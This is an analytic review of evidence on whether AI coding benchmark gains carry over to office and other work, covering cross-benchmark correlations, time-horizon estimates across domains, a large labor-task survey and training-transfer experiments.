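In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the trend over time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. For 19 models and five benchmarks, including a test of writing short functions, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 percent. The remaining differences still correlated across benchmarks at 0.71 on average, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

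Agreement between benchmarks was weaker among the newest models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the following months, and 64 percent among four released after that. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. The share would also fall if the newest models all scored close to the maximum, because the remaining differences would be mostly noise.

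Model size, like release date, could produce a correlation of this kind. Developers often release a large model and a small one together, and the large one is usually better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large public leaderboard appeared to mainly reflect model size. According to Zhu, adjusting those scores for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A fair test of whether coding scores predict performance on office work would therefore compare models of similar size from the same period.

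### Coding and office benchmarks in 2026

No such test seems to exist, but Zhu's comes fairly close. It uses Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, which has the advantage that one organisation ran all the benchmarks. Ninety-six configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu removed the release-date trend from each benchmark's scores and then extracted three factors, which are similar to components but describe only the variation that benchmarks share. The loadings in the table show how strongly each benchmark is associated with each factor after accounting for the other factors.

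| Benchmark | What it tests | Agentic work | Academic knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Command-line tasks | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| τ³-Banking | Banking workflows | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| AA-Omniscience | Broad knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
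| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Terminal-Bench and GDPval load on the same factor. The loadings and the correlations between factors imply a correlation of about 0.8 between Terminal-Bench and GDPval, and about the same between Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking. These correlations are adjusted for release date, so they are good evidence that models which do well on command-line tasks for their age also tend to do well on office tasks.

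Something other than code may link these benchmarks. SciCode is a programming test, but its scores correlate mostly with scores on academic questions. This fits the view that Terminal-Bench and GDPval scores both depend on staying on track through a long task. It also fits a simpler explanation: Artificial Analysis gives models a command line in GDPval too, so agents that use one well have an advantage on both. Neither explanation accounts for AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test whose scores also correlate with the agentic factor. The adjustment for date also doesn't remove differences in size and price, so part of the 0.8 may only reflect large models outperforming small ones.

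The three factors are tentative. Zhu had chosen in advance to decide the number of factors by comparison with random data, as Burnham did, and this method supported only one. Plausible values for GDPval's loading range from 0.44 to 0.99. Removing the release-date trend reduced the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with 96 configurations the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

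Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The targets were Terminal-Bench, GDPval, τ³-Banking and a test of tool use. Release timing and scale alone explained 46 percent of the variation in these scores, and a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent. Using three factors instead of an average raised this to 81 percent, but the improvement disappeared with some prediction methods. The average predicts professional scores well, but it includes the other three targets, so this doesn't show how well coding benchmarks alone would predict those scores.

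*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* finds a similar grouping with a rougher method. It treats two benchmarks as close if models score about equally far above or below average on both. Three ways of sorting 27 benchmarks all put GDPval and APEX-Agents, a test of multi-step professional tasks, in a group with SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and a website-building contest. But the same group contained chess puzzles, and other coding benchmarks such as GSO and WeirdML were in a different group with FrontierMath, so it would be rash to conclude much from the clustering.

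Tests designed for particular occupations may predict performance on office work better than general tests. Zhu describes a study by Wan and colleagues that used both to predict GDPval scores. The occupational tests predicted the scores at least as well as the general tests in most comparisons, but the study included only ten models.

Among the best models, coding scores may predict little because they hardly differ. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points, while their scores differed by up to 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond and up to 26.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so a model that solves 80 percent of them has a sampling error of about 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth. Across a wider set of models, SWE-bench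 scores correlated with Humanity's Last Exam at 0.65, compared with 0.89 for GPQA Diamond.

Many of these analyses use coding scores from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems during training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. If some models have seen more of the problems than others, the scores partly measure memory and will correlate less with office work than real coding skill would.

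Older short-answer tests are a poor substitute for agent benchmarks. *APTBench* (2025) compared general benchmarks, including one for writing short pieces of code, with agent benchmarks for software and customer service. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. Many capable models score close to the maximum on the older tests, which would weaken any correlation, but the result still suggests that answering coding questions and working as a coding agent are different skills.

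### Missing and selectively reported scores

Most combinations of model and benchmark have no published score, and every way of handling the gaps affects the result. Burnham filled each gap with an average from the five most similar neighbours in the data, which is reasonable but makes the data look more orderly than it is and probably enlarges the first component. The clustering exercise at first filled gaps with average scores, and the benchmarks then grouped by release date because those of the same age lacked scores for the same models. Zhu left out incomplete rows, which avoided invented scores but reduced 548 configurations to 96, mostly recent models that evaluators had considered worth testing on every benchmark.

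Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and tried to predict the rest. They hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the other half and from the other models' scores. Half of the estimates were within 4.6 points of the actual score. They also found that they could use five benchmarks to estimate the rest of a model's scores with a typical error of 3.9 points. Only one of the five, Codeforces, is a programming test. The others cover science questions, academic knowledge and visual puzzles.

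These results are impressive for anyone deciding which tests to run, and they held up on newly released models. But the researchers could check their estimates only against published scores, most of which came from the developers themselves. Suppose a developer publishes a model's legal score only when it is about as good as the model's coding score would suggest. A predictor based on such scores would look accurate but overestimate the missing ones. There is no way to tell how often this happens, but some scores are missing. For example, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.3-Codex gave no GDPval score for the previous coding model.

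### Models that rank differently on coding and other work

Even when coding scores correlate highly with scores in other domains, individual models can be much better at coding than at other work. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, improved greatly on command-line tasks but not at all on GDPval.

According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general index would suggest. Recent models still have the lead in software, but the gap in mathematics may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a mathematics index within one point of their general index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

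The top five models on SWE-bench Verified, which included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 from the Chinese company MiniMax, had nearly equal scores. A buyer who looked only at that benchmark could have picked a model nine points worse at science than another of the five.

How strong a model looks at coding can depend heavily on the choice of test. In the data that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, GPT-5.4 is among the top five models for general capability. It is also among the five models furthest from the coding end of their second component, which sets coding and long documents against competition mathematics and web research. Yet VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.4 came second on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, with 56 percent to Claude Opus 4.7's 54. One likely reason is that the tests at the coding end are mostly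 older ones, such as BigCodeBench, while those at the other end include mathematics contests from 2026, so the component may partly separate old benchmarks from new ones.

The gap between models can also depend on the coding benchmark. The models that VentureBeat compares span about 30 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. A forecast of its office work would therefore depend almost entirely on which of the two scores the forecaster used.

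### What a general factor can show

Psychologists have argued since 1904 about what it means when scores on different tests rise together. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, less than in most collections of model scores. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that scores rise together from the claim that a single ability causes it, and many psychologists accept the first without the second. He adds that models are an unusual population. Their developers train them on much of the same text, build each one to improve on the last, and know which benchmarks people will judge them by, and any of these could make scores rise together.

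Krakauer also thinks there is specialisation beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, with an average of −0.24. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Writing short functions still correlated positively with school arithmetic, as did competition mathematics with graduate-level science.

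The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how tests could correlate without any general ability. In a simple version of his idea, there are 100 small, independent skills, and each test uses 70 of them at random. Two such tests share 49 skills on average, so their scores correlate at 49/70, or 0.7, which is about what Epoch found between categories. If one test measures coding and the other office work, training on the 49 shared skills would raise both scores, but training on the 21 skills that only coding uses would raise only the coding score. The correlation among existing models would be 0.7 in either case, so it can't show which skills a developer's latest coding training has improved.

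## How the length of tasks agents can do compares across domains

Correlations show whether the same models lead in two fields, but not how capable those models are in either. A model could lead in both software and office work, yet manage day-long tasks in one and only five-minute tasks in the other. Time horizons put both fields on the same scale. If coding progress reflects general ability, horizons in other fields should grow about as fast as in software, even if they are much shorter. If coding is a special case, horizons should grow more slowly in fields where data and automatic grading are scarce.

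### A formula for horizons in any field

To cover fields outside its own suite, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, drew on scores that other evaluators had already published. It models an agent's chance of success on a task as

success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance accuracy c is the probability of guessing the right answer, which is 1/4 for a question with four choices and zero for a free-response question.

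Suppose an agent with a two-minute horizon attempts an eight-minute task, where the slope is 0.6 and the agent cannot succeed by guessing. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23 percent. On a four-choice question of the same length, guessing would raise this to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.23, or about 42 percent.

At a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software suite, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. The slope also determines how much the horizon shrinks at a stricter success rate. Moving from 50 to 80 percent shortens it about fivefold if the slope is 0.6, but about 47-fold if the slope is 0.25. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if more than half the models on it have a slope below 0.25, because length then predicts difficulty too weakly for a horizon to mean much.

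Estimating both h and β requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon at which the formula gives that score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut gave horizons usually within 25 percent of the original ones and always within a factor of two.

METR counted nine benchmarks, though its appendix describes eleven data sources, including its own suite. The figures for how long tasks take people vary a lot in quality, and Thomas Kwa of METR supplied some of them from his own experience.

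| Source | What it tests | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research tasks | Timed professionals, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in repositories | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems |
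| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 questions, adjusted for the four he got wrong |
| Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | An estimated division of the exam's 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | The average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | The length of demonstrations, increased because people failed 28 percent of tasks |
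| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Driving | Distance, converted at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | The length of the video |
| RLBench | Simulated robot-arm tasks | The length of demonstrations |

### Similar growth from very different levels

Software was in line with several other domains. In software, competitive programming, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

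Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success at an hour-long task, and used figures from surveys and tracking apps. These data may be misleading because drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's product more than self-driving in general.

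Except for driving, these results fit the view that progress is general. But programs can grade mathematics, science questions and OSWorld tasks, just as they can grade code. The comparison therefore shows similar growth beyond code, but not in work that programs can't grade.

### How far behind a shorter horizon is

A gap between two horizons becomes a lag in time if both fields grow at the same steady rate:

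lag = log₂(longer horizon ÷ shorter horizon) × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings, which take about 23 months at four months each. A 40-fold gap is about 21 months and a 100-fold gap about 27. The doubling time matters more than the exact size of the gap. At seven months per doubling, METR's original figure for software since 2019, a 50-fold gap is more than three years.

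A horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes. In January 2026, METR estimated that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a software horizon of 3.5 minutes. By this rough comparison, the computer-use horizon in spring 2025 was slightly shorter than the software horizon had been two years earlier.

The lag between domains stays the same only while their growth rates match. If the length of tasks agents can do doubles every four months in software and every six in computer use, then in two years it doubles six times in software and four times in computer use, so a 50-fold gap becomes 200-fold. Benchmark data this noisy could easily hide a difference in growth rates of that size.

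METR suggested that even fields with horizons of seconds to minutes in 2025 might reach days to weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour working week requires about ten doublings, which would take about three and a half years at four months per doubling, or five years at six months. The extrapolation is consistent with the measured rates if those rates continue.

### Horizons since 2025

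The horizons in that comparison are now out of date. Claude Mythos Preview's sixteen hours is about ten times the software horizon of spring 2025, and the working week reported for Kinniment and colleagues' longer tasks is more than twice as long as that. Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period and the tasks. With the enlarged suite of January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days with the older suite. Changing some of the tasks within one field can shift the rate this much, so small differences between fields in that rate mean little.

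Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with 2026 models. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still cites the 2025 ratio for computer use. If that ratio still held, a sixteen-hour software horizon would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes of computer use.

OSWorld is a poor test of how long a task agents can do because its tasks are so short, with a median human time of about 112 seconds, as Ho notes. If every task took exactly that long and the slope were 0.6, a score of 90 percent would imply a horizon of 24 minutes and 95 percent would imply 56 minutes, so five more points would more than double the estimate. Longer workflows, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, are more informative.

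More recent estimates cover cybersecurity, a field close to software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agents find and exploit weaknesses in test systems, and calculates their horizon at 80 percent success. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software results at the same 80 percent threshold, so horizons in the two fields have grown at nearly the same pace.

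AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the highest horizon estimates are very uncertain.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking and tested ten security professionals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours, and horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at twelve hours. That fourfold difference is two doublings, or a lag of eight to eleven months at recent rates, though Lyptus's limit of two million tokens may explain part of the gap.

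These results are weak evidence that gains in coding transfer widely to other domains. Much of the work in these cyber tasks is reading, writing and running code, so better coding should help agents do them even if it doesn't help in any other domain.

### Problems with comparing horizons

METR lacked task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena, so its horizon estimates for computer use depend on the assumed slope of 0.6. If a model scored 23 percent on a hypothetical benchmark of eight-minute tasks, its implied horizon would be two minutes with a slope of 0.6, 30 seconds with 0.3, and four minutes with 1.2. METR could measure the slope on LiveCodeBench and found it much steeper than 0.6. Assuming a slope of 0.6 there greatly overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

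Some of the gap in computer use may also have had little to do with the difficulty of long tasks. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 percent of the 550 failures it examined. The agents often had a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place, so more accurate clicking could have lengthened the horizon without better planning. This may not explain the results on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure as text and still had short horizons.

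Converting a gap into a lag also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models and 228 software tasks. They allowed for a curved relationship between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for models, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost four of the 5.6 doublings between 2 and 100 minutes fall in this flat stretch. If computer use has a similar one, it was closer to software in 2025 than the number of doublings suggests.

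Horizon levels also depend on the choice of benchmark. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical problems and treats them as summaries of that one benchmark, because they vary with the human baseline and the type of task. A horizon based on one man's practice at programming puzzles is not strictly comparable with one based on paid engineers, even if both are in minutes.

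METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because they are easy to score and therefore easy to train on. Benchmark designers may also prefer fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look more uniform across fields than it is. The benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

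Differences between benchmarks and real work can be nearly as large as differences between fields. Naam estimates that the length of research tasks agents can do with 80 percent success is about nine minutes inside Google and, after an upward adjustment, sixteen minutes inside OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks is 15 to 27 times as long as these estimates. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A short horizon in office work could therefore come from realistic conditions rather than the subject matter.

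In some fields, longer tasks are not much harder for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that success would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it, METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero.

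Price was no better a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs. METR suggests reporting a plain success rate in such cases.

### A survey of more than 6,000 labor-market tasks

Task length is also a weak guide to difficulty across a much wider range of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET. The researchers used GPT-4 to select those in which a language model might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into concrete assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information, and collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

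Workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation judged the results. Each worker first confirmed that an assignment was realistic and representative, then rated five answers and estimated how long the assignment would take a person. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would view the work, and a 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. After quality checks, the data contained 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 assignments, based on 6,648 tasks.

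Overall, 60 percent of the answers were at least minimally sufficient. About half matched or exceeded the work of an average employee, and 27 percent exceeded it. On assignments that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

Success fell very slowly as assignments got longer. When an assignment was ten times as long, the log odds of success were 0.27 lower, enough to lower a 60 percent success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The slope per doubling was about 0.08, less than a third of the 0.25 that METR requires before it treats a horizon as meaningful. Fitting the curve to each model separately made little difference in most cases.

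Because the curve is flat, whether models were far ahead of their software horizons or far behind them depends on the success rate used. Extending the 2024 result to 50 percent success gives a horizon of about 48 hours, while METR estimated a software horizon of six to nine minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. At 80 percent success, the horizon in the MIT data never exceeded about five minutes, even for the newest models.

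Growth in the horizon, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate, is equally hard to interpret. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in software, but each doubling corresponds to a gain of only about two percentage points in success rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

The MIT survey compares the steep curve found in software to a crashing wave and its own flat one to a rising tide. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, success on software tasks of a given length rises from 10 to 90 percent in about two and a half years. At the survey's pace, the same rise would take about 12 years. That would give workers longer to adapt, although models would be improving at nearly all of workers' text-based tasks at once.

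If the trend, which includes no 2026 models, continues, then by 2030 models will complete most of these assignments to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time, depending on length. The projected rate for work better than an average employee's is 78 to 91 percent. Mertens and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

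The models succeeded about as often in computing and mathematical occupations (55.6 percent) as in architecture and engineering (55.1 percent) and management (56.0 percent). The average assignment in each of these fields took 17 to 21 hours. Office and administrative support had a higher success rate, 63.9 percent, but its assignments averaged only about three hours. Law had the lowest rate, 49.8 percent. Computing should have had a clear lead if abundant code data made models better at everything programmers do. But the models had no tools, so they could not run a program and correct it, which is where coding agents have their main advantage.

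### Why the two pictures differ

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's software data with their own method and got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the slope for their own data. Leaving out the shortest software tasks only changed the slope to −0.99. They calculated that workers' time estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 in the median case to explain the difference. Errors that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones would still flatten the curve somewhat.

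The content of the tasks is a more plausible explanation. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, and gives the example of debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. In the MIT survey, a model reads a short brief and writes one answer. An employee might need 20 hours for the same assignment because she has to find documents and talk to colleagues, but the brief already contains what she would have learned. The survey leaves out opening files, using software and long exchanges with other people, so it is better evidence of what models know about many occupations than of how long they can act on their own.

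Differences in difficulty between assignments of the same length may also matter. If they are large, length will predict success poorly, however an agent behaves within each assignment. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a curve of success against length can't separate these differences from changes in the risk of failure as a task goes on. Suppose the risk of failure in every hour is 50 percent for half of a set of tasks and 10 percent for the other half. The overall failure rate is 30 percent in the first hour and about 24 percent in the second, because more of the hard tasks have already failed. The agent appears to become more reliable, although the risk in each task never changes. Running the same agent repeatedly on the same task can separate the two effects, but each answer in the MIT survey was a single attempt.

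The MIT study also had a lower quality bar, since an answer passed if a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient. The lower bar helps explain the high success rates but not the flat curve, because the slope was even flatter, at −0.21, when the researchers counted only answers better than an average employee's.

Grading could also explain some of the flatness. A test suite runs the program, so one serious mistake can fail the whole task, but a worker grading a 700-word plan by reading it may overlook a wrong assumption that would ruin the project months later. Such mistakes are probably more common in longer assignments, and if graders miss them, success will appear to fall less with length than it actually does.

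## Whether training in one domain improves agents in another

Success rates and time horizons measure how well agents do different kinds of work, but only a training experiment can show whether practice in one field caused gains in another. Researchers have run many such experiments with mathematics, puzzles and games, but few with software-engineering agents.

### What a clean test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether practice on software makes an agent better at bookkeeping. Ideally, they would start with three copies of one model. They would leave the first copy alone, train the second on software, and train the third on bookkeeping with the same budget. All three copies would then take the same bookkeeping test in the same harness. The share of the possible gain that carries over is

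transfer ratio = (score after software training − starting score) ÷ (score after bookkeeping training − starting score)

If the starting model scores 20 percent, the software copy 26 and the bookkeeping copy 40, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.3. A ratio of zero means nothing carried over, and a negative ratio means the software training made the model worse at bookkeeping. Without the bookkeeping copy, researchers could show that transfer happens but not how large it is, because a six-point gain is much more impressive if dedicated training would have added eight points than if it would have added 40.

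The software training must also contain no bookkeeping. This is hard to guarantee because bookkeeping can enter indirectly, for example through a stronger model whose work the copy imitates. Finally, the researchers should repeat the training several times. Reinforcement learning relies on randomly sampled attempts, so two runs from the same starting model can end with different scores. A longer final test doesn't remove that variation.

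### Code in pre-training

The best-known early result comes from *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024), which compared small models pre-trained with and without code. Adding code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2 percent in relative terms, so a score of 50 would become about 54.

That finding supports the idea that models learn something general from code, but it doesn't show that more coding practice would improve today's agents. Developers now routinely include code in pre-training, so current models already have this benefit. The tests also measured how well models answer questions, whereas an agent has to act over many steps. Later experiments have mostly studied reinforcement learning, with mixed results. Practice on mathematics or puzzles often improves a model's answers to other kinds of questions, but practice in one agent environment often makes it worse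 in others.

### Mathematics, puzzles and conversation

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate more than 100 kinds of reasoning task and check the answers. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, each on one category of task. Training on algorithmic tasks, which require working through a procedure, raised the model's score on algebra from 23.8 to 52.9 percent and on geometry from 0.8 to 23.2 percent.

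Shared reasoning skill could explain these gains, but other results suggest that some of the improvement may come from something simpler that different kinds of practice have in common, such as learning to finish an answer in the form the checker expects. The copy trained on games gained 21.8 points on algebra, even though it stopped improving at games early. Algebra practice and algorithmic practice raised the arithmetic score by similar amounts, from 29.6 percent to 46.1 and 45.2 percent respectively.

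The gains also depended on the starting model. After practice on generated mathematics tasks, Qwen improved by 9.7 points on an established mathematics benchmark, while Llama-3.2-3B improved by 1.1. The cross-domain comparison did not include copies of the model trained on the target category, so it gives no transfer ratios.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They tested each trained model on the other three fields, and nine of the twelve results were better than the starting model's. Training on mathematics improved results in every other field, with the largest gain, 25.9 points, in general knowledge.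 Training on SQL also improved general knowledge but lowered the mathematics result by 4.0 points, and none of the models trained on other fields reached 13 percent on SQL.

These figures are guaranteed minimums, so they understate the models' accuracy. For a test with m problems and n attempts at each, the minimum at 95 percent confidence is the measured accuracy less

(1 + 1/√n) · √(ln 40 / 2m)

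With 4,096 problems and 64 attempts at each, the deduction is about 2.4 points. If the researchers subtracted the starting model's measured accuracy, as they did in their main results, SQL training actually lowered mathematics accuracy by only about 1.6 points.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences in answer format. Mathematics and general knowledge both required the final answer in the same kind of marked box, while SQL required different markers and let the model query the database over several turns. A model that had learned from mathematics to box its answers would score better on general knowledge even if it reasoned no better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that mathematical training gives a model broadly useful ways of reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, so it is too early to conclude that mathematics is a more general subject than SQL.

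Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm and number of passes through the data. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, with scores from a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

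| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME | Harder competition mathematics | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult open-ended requests | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
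| AlpacaEval 2 | Open-ended requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

On MATH500, conversation training achieved 93 percent of the gain from dedicated mathematics training, and on AIME it achieved 61 percent. On Arena-Hard, mathematics training achieved 71 percent of the gain from dedicated conversation training, and on AlpacaEval 2 it achieved 45 percent. By this measure, conversation training transferred to mathematics better than the reverse. In raw points, however, mathematics training raised Arena-Hard by far more than conversation training raised any mathematics score.

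Changing only the reward made little difference. A third copy trained on mathematics with scores from the reward model reached 65.8 percent on Arena-Hard, barely more than the copy scored by a checking program. Conversation improved more when the model also trained on open-ended prompts.

This experiment doesn't fully meet the condition that training contain nothing from the target domain. The conversation prompts covered many subjects, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may itself favour correct reasoning. The starting model also had no post-training, so almost any sensible training might have helped it use abilities it already had. Both copies gained about 24 points on HumanEval, although one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation.

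Results also depended on the post-training method. When a copy of the model was trained to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions instead of with reinforcement learning, its MATH500 score fell to 65.8 percent and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 43.4 to 10.1 percent. A failure to transfer may therefore come from the training method, even if the two domains have a lot in common.

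### What makes agent training carry over

Agents face an additional difficulty because each environment has its own actions and its own way of describing what happened. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in others, repeating every experiment with three random seeds. The environments included ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product that meets a shopper's requirements), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid), and SciWorld (simulated laboratory experiments).

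The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers made a second starting model by training the original to imitate example runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table gives the second model's success rates, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
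| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. Training in ALFWorld lowered the model's SciWorld score by 8 points, although both environments involve moving around rooms and handling objects. Training in SciWorld itself raised that score by 20.2 points, so the transfer ratio from ALFWorld to SciWorld is about −0.4. In three further training runs, which started from a model without the imitation stage, success in untrained environments fell in four of six cases and rose by at most 1.5 points in the other two.

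Training did less harm to performance in other environments when the training environment gave the agent more to read and required longer sequences of actions. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban did the least harm, and training in ALFWorld did the most. Realism mattered little, since training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, preserved more skill in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores did. How much the models had learned doesn't seem to explain the differences either. When the researchers continued the Sokoban training until the gain in Sokoban exceeded the gains in ALFWorld and WebShop, it still did less harm than training in those two.

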